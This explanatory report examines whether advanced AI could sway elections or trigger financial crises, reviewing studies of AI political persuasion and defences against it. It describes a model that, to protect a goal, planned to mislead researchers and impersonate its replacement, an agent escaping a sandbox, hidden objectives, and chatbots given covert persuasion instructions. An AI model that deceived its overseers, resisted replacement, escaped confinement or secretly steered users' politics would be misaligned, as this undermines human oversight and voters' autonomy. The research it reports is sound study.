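# Could a superintelligent AI manipulate politics and crash financial markets? Mechanisms, evidence and defences

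## What is the risk, and what would have to happen for it to come true?

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that a very capable system could distort public debate and elections, set off a financial collapse, or do both. It might do so on behalf of whoever controls it, or in pursuit of aims that nobody meant it to have. Propaganda and market panics are much older than computers, but it is uncertain how much a machine better than people at strategy and persuasion would change them.

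A short story by Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, describes the political half of the risk in detail. It opens his 2017 book *Life 3.0* and also appears in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*. A secret group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, builds an AI named Prometheus whose one great talent is programming other AI systems. The team starts it on a Friday morning. By nightfall Prometheus has redesigned itself several times and begins earning money from online piecework, using thousands of accounts under fictitious names. The team then launches a media company, which within about three months takes in more than $100 million a day from animated series that Prometheus makes. Next, the team sets up free news channels that carry no advertising and lose money by design. In politically divided countries, each faction gets its own channel, apparently with a different owner. After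 about two years, when the channels are the most trusted in the world, the team starts using them to persuade viewers. Country after country elects parties that embrace the team's seven slogans and run candidates Prometheus selected.

Finance plays only a small part in the plot. The team considers making its fortune on the stock market but decides that selling products pays better. Share prices later fall worldwide because listed companies cannot compete with the Omega firms, but this is a long decline rather than a crash.

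Tegmark presents the story as fiction, and its outcome depends on several assumptions. Prometheus improves itself at a runaway pace, no rival has anything comparable, and the project stays secret. The AI remains on a computer with no internet connection and keeps following orders. Viewers come to trust the channels and then vote the way the channels lean. Some of these assumptions already look unrealistic. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a November issue of a weekly newsletter, covered new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the leading developers have close rivals. Confinement has also failed at least once. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox (a sealed-off test environment).

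### Who is steering

Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including strategy and persuasion. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition, under which a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. The paper adds that such a system could still be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, meets neither definition because it can do nothing else.

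Misuse is people directing an AI to do harm. Misalignment is an AI pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them in a similar way, by whether the human or the AI is the adversary. But its definition of misuse is narrower and covers only users who act against the developer's wishes. It would exclude a developer who used its own system against the public, and that case is too important in politics to leave out. It helps to separate three cases.

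In the first case, people use a powerful AI as a tool. Days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters and urged them to "save their vote" for November. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) uses the episode to show how cheap such deception has become, while tracing and correcting it still costs about as much as before.

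In the second, a company or a state steers an AI that the public already relies on, as with the Omega Team's news channels. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a quieter process, in which governments that buy AI systems for public work also take on the developer's rules for the model, and this moves authority away from elected officials. This can happen even if no single answer from the model is false or harmful. A more sinister version would use a hidden objective, a purpose that someone secretly trains into a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have trained simple hidden objectives into models, and that some fear a small group could gain covert influence this way. Others expect ordinary security measures to prevent it, and nobody has established that it is feasible in practice. OpenAI writes in *Built for broad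 benefit* that it does not want power concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals, but outsiders would need some way to check whether it acts on that intention.

In the third, the AI acts for aims of its own. Tegmark expects this of Prometheus, and Impett's *Prometheus Wired* notes his insistence that the machine would inevitably escape its makers' control. Bengio and colleagues reproduce an exchange from a 2024 experiment that hints at how manipulation might arise. Researchers told Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model, to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that a new model would replace it. In its private reasoning, the model decided to be vague, and later to pose as the replacement. This is evidence that a model can mislead people about itself to serve a goal. It is much weaker evidence that a model would adopt such a goal unprompted, because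 the researchers supplied both the goal and the instruction to protect it. People could also lose control more slowly, through gradual disempowerment, by handing over one decision after another because their competitors do.

These cases call for different defences, and a defence against one can make another worse. An AI that faithfully does what people ask will also do it for people with bad intentions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse for this reason, though they think the conflict is avoidable in principle. The cases can also combine, as in Shah and colleagues' example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious human to help it escape.

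Some harms occur without any person or AI intending them. Shah and colleagues set aside two such categories: mistakes, where the AI does not know that its action will do damage, and structural risks, where many people and systems interact badly and no single one is at fault. Structural failures are rare in elections but do occur in markets.

### From a message to an election result

Much of the political worry concerns influence operations: organised, deceptive attempts to shift opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind them. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a collaboration between OpenAI and two university research centres, stresses that this definition does not depend on whether the message is true. A real news story can be part of an operation if a fake local resident spreads it, while an openly partisan advertisement full of errors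 need not be. The Omega channels therefore qualify, even though their secret slogan included "nothing but the truth".

To change an election, an operation has to make its content, get it in front of people, change what they believe, and have the changed beliefs alter votes or official decisions. If any step fails, that route to harm ends. AI has plainly made content cheap to produce, but Bengio and colleagues note that distributing it tends to cost more. Reach can also be very uneven. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* cites research on the 2016 US election in which 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news. Changing beliefs is harder still when people hear competing views. The same work cites a comparison of Twitter users who had interacted with accounts of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda outfit, with users who had not.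 The comparison found no substantial effect on political attitudes in late 2017.

A campaign's effect on an election is the product of several rates, so it shrinks quickly at each step. In an invented example, a campaign reaches 20% of voters, changes the opinions of 5% of those it reaches, and leads 25% of that group to switch candidate. The share of all voters who switch is 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.25%. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by half a percentage point, enough to change the result in only a few close elections. A superintelligence would increase the risk to the extent that it raised several of these rates at once.

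An operation can manipulate politics without persuading voters. It may set out to distract people from an awkward story, or to bring existing supporters onto the street. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and neither would have happened without it. Large numbers of AI-run accounts could fake public agreement, and a campaign that convinces nobody may still leave people doubting honest sources. The Omegas also bribed officials. Blocking one route stops the harm that would have come through it, but a capable adversary will look for another.

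### How researchers measure persuasion

Claims about the third link rest mostly on experiments. Researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, show them a text or have them talk with an AI, and ask again. The persuasion effect is the average change the message caused, which is why a control group matters.

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers randomly split 2,000 people into two equal groups. One group discusses a proposed tax with an AI that argues for it, and the other, the control group, discusses something unrelated. Support for the tax rises from 40% to 47% in the first group and from 40% to 42% in the control group. The effect of the argument is 5 percentage points, not 7, because support rises by 2 points even without it. Perhaps there is good news about the tax that week, or answering the question twice makes people warmer towards it.

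Many studies measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of asking for a yes or no. If average agreement is 50 in the control group and 55 in the treatment group, researchers may also call that a difference of 5 points. Everybody could have moved slightly, or a few people could have moved a long way, so the figure does not mean that 5% of people changed sides.

To compare results across different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. If the standard deviation is 25, a 5-point rise is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who heard the argument would be more favourable than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if the argument had no effect. If people mostly agree already and the standard deviation is only 10, the same 5-point rise is 0.5 standard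 deviations.

The effect of AI persuasion also needs to be compared with that of human persuasion. In one experiment with 8,221 participants that Bengio and colleagues list, AI-written propaganda moved opinion by 21.2 points, while real covert propaganda moved it by 23. In a trivia experiment, by contrast, AI systems shifted people's beliefs about the right answer by 17 points, compared with 9 for human persuaders. In most of these studies, people had agreed to pay attention and reported their views shortly after reading or talking, so the effects may not carry over to a vote held weeks later, after much else has happened.

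### From a false signal to a financial crisis

The market version begins with a shock, such as a false report that traders or their programs believe, a burst of automated trades, or a cyberattack that stops a bank from making payments. For the harm to grow, the shock has to force investors to sell or frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. Then the losses have to bring down institutions that owe money to others, so that the failures spread. Here too, the harm stops if any step fails. A correction may come before many people trade on the report, investors may be able to wait rather than sell, or a bank may have enough capital to absorb its losses.

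Whether the second link holds depends largely on liquidity and leverage. Liquidity is how easily an owner can raise cash from an asset without a large loss. Shares in a big company are usually liquid, but a bank's ten-year loan to a shopping centre is not. The bank may have funded that loan with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time, so it can own more than it owes and still run out of cash if enough depositors withdraw their money at the same time.

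Leverage is investing with borrowed money. Suppose a fund puts in $10 million of its own, borrows $90 million and buys $100 million of bonds. If the bonds fall by 5%, the fund holds $95 million of bonds but still owes $90 million, so its own stake has halved to $5 million. If its lenders limit its holdings to ten times its own money, the ratio it started with, it must sell $45 million of bonds, nearly half of what it has left. Those sales push the price down again and force the next fund to sell, even if neither fund believes the original rumour.

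Prices can fall sharply without causing a financial crisis. Eisenpress (2024), in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, points to the flash crash of 2010, when algorithms helped erase a trillion dollars from the value of the US stock market faster than people could intervene, though nobody on Wall Street wanted it. The example is a fair warning about speed, but prices recovered most of their losses that afternoon and no major bank failed. In 2008, the losses fell on banks that had borrowed heavily and could not raise cash, and credit became scarce even for firms and households that had never traded a mortgage bond. To cause a crisis, deliberately or by accident, an AI would have to produce something closer to 2008.

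### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI already outperforms people in many fields. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, after it had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics for more than a century. Genewein and colleagues list other feats more directly relevant to security, including an AI that found nearly a thousand flaws in the widely used operating system Linux and drafted fixes for them. They judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to match an ordinary person across most cognitive tasks.

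Superintelligence in the full sense does not exist yet, but Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think it could arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that AIs capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that they might not. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, treat superintelligence as something still to be built. On 30 November they proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far it may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. According to Constantin, they suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is an awkward measure of political risk because a model could become much better at predicting text without anyone knowing whether it had become better at changing voters' minds, which has to be tested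 in trials with people.

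## How persuasive is AI in a political conversation?

Text conversations of around ten minutes with the AI systems of 2025 and early 2026 moved people's political opinions by between about 2 and 16 points on a 100-point scale. The size of the shift depended on the topic and on how hard the researchers had pushed the system to persuade. AI was more persuasive than campaign advertisements, professional canvassers and champion debaters. But most of the effect wore off within months, and nearly all the evidence comes from paid participants.

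The largest set of experiments was published in *Science* in December 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) on 76,977 UK adults. In each conversation, a model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven, or about nine minutes.

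Conversation persuaded people more than a written message did. A 200-word text by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more. For the larger GPT-4.5, the text moved opinion by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear benefit from interaction, but its sample was much smaller and could easily have missed a difference of three points.

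### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg's team varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the person. Size, measured by the computing power used in initial training, mattered less than one might expect. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of about 1.6 points. On that trend, a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the best ones then available would add about 3.2 points to the 10.6 that those models achieved.

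Post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, had a larger effect. Developers do it in different and mostly secret ways. Two versions of GPT-4o, of the same size but with different post-training, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, though OpenAI had presumably not set out to make the newer version better at political persuasion.

The researchers also tried post-training for persuasion. They used more than 56,000 conversations to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will shift the listener's view. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For freely downloadable models, this added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. For commercial models it added only 0.6, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to make much difference.

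The gain for a small model is more worrying. According to the preprint, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. A propagandist would therefore not need access to leading developers' best models, and safeguards on those models would not stop someone who trained a small one.

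The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The experiment compared a bare request to be as persuasive as possible with prompts based on particular theories of persuasion. The best prompt, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for the bare request. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own moral values, is popular among political scientists, but prompts for it did worse than the bare request. So did prompts for deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about personal experience and listens without judging. These techniques may still work well when people use them, since the experiment tested only AI's use of them.

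Giving models information about the listener made them only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the person's starting opinion and reasons, and others also used age, gender, party and similar details. This added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. About eighteen months earlier, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had found no significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to the reader. The newer study's sample was large enough to detect a small advantage. These results give little support to the common fear that AI could influence elections by fitting messages to each voter's psychology.

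The researchers then estimated that using the best model, prompt, training and personal data together could shift views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

### More claims, less accuracy

Persuasive conversations tended to contain many factual claims. Across the prompts in the *Science* experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 under other prompts.

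Many of the extra claims were wrong. An automated fact-checker, which the team validated against professionals, rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% under the information prompt, and in one experiment GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56%. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions.

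The false claims themselves do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one large Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information prompt. False claims also had no added effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A more likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce more evidence produces worse evidence. The trade-off may also be avoidable. Training Llama models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by about 5 points without changing how persuasive they were.

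The distinction offers limited reassurance about public debate, because a campaign could spread many falsehoods by telling its chatbot to win arguments, without ever asking it to deceive anyone.

### Voters choosing between candidates

Opinions on a policy may be easier to change than a preference for a presidential candidate. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could shift candidate preferences in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same month. Before the 2024 US election, they randomly assigned 2,306 citizens to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They instructed it to be polite, stick to facts and acknowledge the other person's views.

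Gabriela Czarnek told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. These are average changes on a 100-point scale of preference, not shares of voters who would switch. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that the shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially larger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. The researchers estimated that it was roughly four times the effect others had measured for advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

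The effects were larger when the team ran similar experiments with about 1,500 people in the week before Canada's April 2025 election and about 2,100 before Poland's presidential election that year. The average shift in those two countries was ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The biggest change came among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, reports a shift of nearly 15 points among those who had been sceptical. By late 2024 most Americans had heard years of argument about Trump and far less about psychedelics, which may account for much of the difference. If so, AI persuasion matters most in referendums, local races and primaries, where voters know less at the start.

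Facts mattered here too, as the effect in Canada fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the chatbot from using them. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the instruction themselves, although banning facts may also make a chatbot worse in other ways. According to the paper's *Peer Review File*, the chatbots arguing for Trump made less accurate claims than those arguing for Harris, even though both were told to be truthful.

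### Against campaign advertisements

Lin's comparison with advertising relied on other researchers' experiments, which had different participants and settings. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared a chatbot with a real campaign video in the same trial. Its two experiments had 19,145 US participants and covered seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The topics were a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The paper reports the change in the share of people who supported the chatbot's side, so its figures are not comparable with the average shifts on a 100-point scale.

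On immigration, a 30- to 60-second video advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with the AI models raised it by 20.3. The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers instead took a figure from their own earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. The resulting comparison was 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for AI.

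Their earlier study, which used an older model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues conclude that general gains in ability have made the models more persuasive. That may be right, but some of the chatbot's advantage over a short video may come from holding people's attention for longer. The typical chatbot in the first experiment wrote 614 words over seven turns, which takes a few minutes to read.

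The models' effects differed in the second experiment, run in November 2025, in which each model argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The margins of error overlap, but Claude also came first and Grok last on each topic. All four models moved people more when arguing for the two policies than when arguing against them. This is poor evidence that AI is better at arguing for the left, because the people on each side were different to start with.

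One result from Chen and colleagues contradicts the *Science* experiments. They first used the same information prompt and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but it cut GPT-5's effect almost in half, from 20.4 points to 11.0. The researchers also rated 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Prominent use of sources and numbers had no association with opinion change, while suggestions for practical action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association. Those suggestions may persuade people, or chatbots may make them in response to signs that someone is already changing their mind. The researchers warn against reading the association as cause and effect.

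### Against skilled human persuaders

A human persuader in conversation is a harder test for AI than an advertisement, because a person can reply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with a total of 18,978 conversations. Participants typed messages to a partner without knowing whether it was a person or one of several leading models. The control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

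The researchers gave the human side several advantages. To find talented amateurs, they held a four-round tournament among 1,154 people and invited back the top tenth. They also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the policy positions everyone would argue. The debaters had three weeks' notice and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best persuader in each skilled group won £1,000.

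| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's effect was about 13 points, and it was more persuasive than people on all ten issues. None of the 275 members of the public and debaters was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with people, depending on the group.

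Next, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching may have helped slightly, but the 1-point improvement was within the margin of error, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made some of the systems write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. In the first experiment, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. The restricted systems had exactly the same average effect as the coached debaters, with an uncertainty of about 1.7 points either way.

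### Why quantity matters

When its speed was limited, AI was about as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater. Without the limit, it had an advantage because it wrote more than five times as much per reply, with no wait. Because the researchers assigned the speed limit at random, this is firm evidence that AI's output rate causes its lead.

Why the extra text persuades people is less certain. Hackenburg and colleagues think the reason is the number of factual claims. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. Participants also rated the slowed AI much lower on the strength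 of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Its ratings for how well it understood participants fell by only about half as much.

The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive, which fits this account less well. The debaters had increased their claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies a total of roughly five. They may have picked stronger claims or used the rest of their words more effectively.

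The results of Chen and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with this account. Part of the conflict may come from how the teams measured information, because Chen's team rated the prominence of sources and numbers on a scale of 1 to 5, whereas Hackenburg's teams counted claims. Newer models may also give plenty of facts by default, so that telling them to do so changes little or replaces something that worked better. A trial that varied the number of claims while holding length and speed fixed would help to resolve the conflict, but none of these teams ran one.

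If AI persuades through the number of claims it makes, people have little protection against false ones. In the same experiments with debaters and canvassers, listeners were about as likely to feel that their partner had "lied or made things up" whether a large or small share of the partner's claims were false. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so accuracy depends a good deal on who trains and instructs the model.

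The mechanism also suggests a limit, because people can read only so fast and an AI that speaks aloud must talk at a pace listeners can follow. Its advantage over skilled people could well be smaller on the phone than on a screen, though these experiments did not test that.

### Getting people to act

Campaigns want people to do things, such as vote, give money or turn up. In two experiments with 17,950 responses, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked UK adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects from nuclear war to the treatment of pigs. After a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. In the first experiment, they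 also gave 8 pence more of their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

Surprisingly, how much an approach changed people's opinions was only weakly related to how many signatures it produced. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and prompt, and the correlation between their effects on support for a petition and on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The second compared eight persuasion strategies and found a correlation of 0.18. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of the eight ways to get a signature, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

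Opinions and actions may still be related. With only eight strategies, the measured correlation of 0.18 is statistically compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any relationship hard to detect. There is stronger evidence that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. So AI can help a campaign both by persuading doubters and by moving supporters to act, and a test of one effect is a poor guide to the other.

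The experiments with human experts also tested whether persuasion led people to act. Eighteen canvassers from a British fundraising firm, which had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to win donations to that charity. Each participant had a £1 bonus to keep or give away. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The model was instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves, which is different from giving facts about an issue. However, giving up part of a small windfall is much easier than changing one's vote or spending a Saturday knocking on doors.

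### How long the effect lasts

In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after one month. Lin's team found that about a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

The longest follow-up comes from the experiments with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the same political issues. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when participants received a second £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

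A conversation in spring would therefore have little effect on an autumn election, but one in the last two weeks of a campaign could still have much of its effect on polling day. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect, which matters because many people talk to a chatbot every week.

### What the experiments leave out

Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk, and the researchers paid them for it. In comments on the *Science* paper published by Science Media Centre Spain, one expert objected that real campaigns don't pay people, or brief them and get their consent as research ethics require. Voters outside a study can also ignore the chatbot or leave at any time. Participants chose to stay for seven turns, which suggests that they found the conversations interesting, but they had already signed up for a study.

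The effects lasted five months or more, which makes it less likely that people were merely telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, because few would keep that up for so long. Lin's participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and their preferences still moved (Nature Asia, 2025), so ignorance of the AI's purpose cannot explain the results.

All the conversations were in writing, and the human experts were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A friend, a doctor or a local councillor might be more persuasive than the AI without making any checkable claims. The experiments ended by May 2026, so they don't cover models released since then.

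Finally, the persuader in these experiments had no opponent. In an election the other side would run its own chatbots, and two equally persuasive ones might largely cancel each other out. Opponents could also try to discredit the chatbot. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT changed fewer minds when a short message beforehand warned people that it was biased against their side.

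## Do these effects carry over to everyday life and to votes?

Outside survey experiments, the effects look much smaller. In an eight-week field experiment in 2026, a chatbot that slipped political arguments into everyday conversations moved opinions about a tenth as much as a single argument made openly. Most of the conversations gave it no chance to bring up politics. The result is less reassuring for voters who ask a chatbot for political advice, or for elections close enough that a very small shift could matter.

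### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service with web search, voice and the other features people expect from ChatGPT or Claude. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks, participants used the service for paid tasks, such as planning trips, so that they would get used to it and trust it.

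In August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot received a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. This is stealth persuasion, in which a chatbot inserts an argument into a conversation about something else, such as jobs or taxes. The instruction allowed one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation, and only where they fitted naturally. Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one overt conversation in which a chatbot argued directly against their view.

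The researchers chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to move. American politicians rarely discuss it, so few voters have firm views, and it is relevant to many everyday questions about work and money. An AI company might also plausibly promote it as a response to jobs lost to AI.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question index (standard deviations) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
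| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, a standard measure of uncertainty. The stealth effect on the index is only just distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point shift on the monthly payment is not distinguishable from zero.

### The exposure bottleneck

A chatbot can persuade people about a topic only if the topic comes up, and in ordinary use it seldom does. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had come across the topic. The researchers then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested financial topics on its home page. They did this for all three groups to keep the comparison fair. Even so, 40% of the stealth group never encountered the topic.

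The rarity of the stealth arguments explains only part of the gap between the stealth and overt effects. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for the people the chatbot never reached, the effect on the rest was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the overt effect. Participants whose earlier conversations suggested many openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with few, but their views moved no further. Passing remarks may be too short to persuade, since a typical stealth conversation contained about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the overt one, and earlier experiments had suggested that much of AI's persuasive power comes from how much it writes.

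Timing also makes the gap look wider. The overt group answered the survey straight after the conversation, but someone in the stealth group might have heard the last argument weeks before. If the overt effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the *Science* experiments, it would fall within a month to about 0.14 standard deviations, which is four times the stealth effect rather than ten times. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later that could have checked this, but cancelled it because the stealth effect in the first survey was so small.

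### Forcing the subject

A chatbot's owner could get past the bottleneck by making it raise politics more often, but would risk being discovered. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. When a user of the social network X asked how many times the broadcaster HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then ranted about "white genocide", according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a similar reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

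The episode lasted a few hours. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The company reversed the change and said someone had got around its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident that February.

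Users caught Grok quickly because its answers were obviously off-topic and appeared in public. A subtle slant in private conversations would be harder to spot. Still, participants in the stealth experiment rated their chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than people using the unmodified chatbot did. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company using covert persuasion would lose customers. That seems plausible, but these differences were small, at around an eighth of a standard deviation. The stealth group also trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, though the message count is weak evidence because the researchers paid everyone to have ten conversations a week.

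Discovery can also weaken the persuasion itself, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found when they warned people about a chatbot's bias.

### When voters bring up politics themselves

An assistant doesn't have to bring up politics if a voter asks about it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for strategic advice on the Los Angeles mayoral primary. She wanted to help stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than city council member Nithya Raman. In October, NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) found voters using AI in the same way for the midterm elections.

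People rarely make such requests. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections and voting made up about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation about 0.01%. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that only 3% of political conversations in April and May ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primaries in May, the share of conversations about politics was about 20% higher than it otherwise would have been.

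A small share of conversations can still involve many people. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks. If each conversation had a 0.51% chance of being about the election, about a third of such users would discuss it at least once in that time. The real proportion is probably lower, because people who follow politics closely are likely to account for many of these conversations. These people also tend to be the hardest to persuade.

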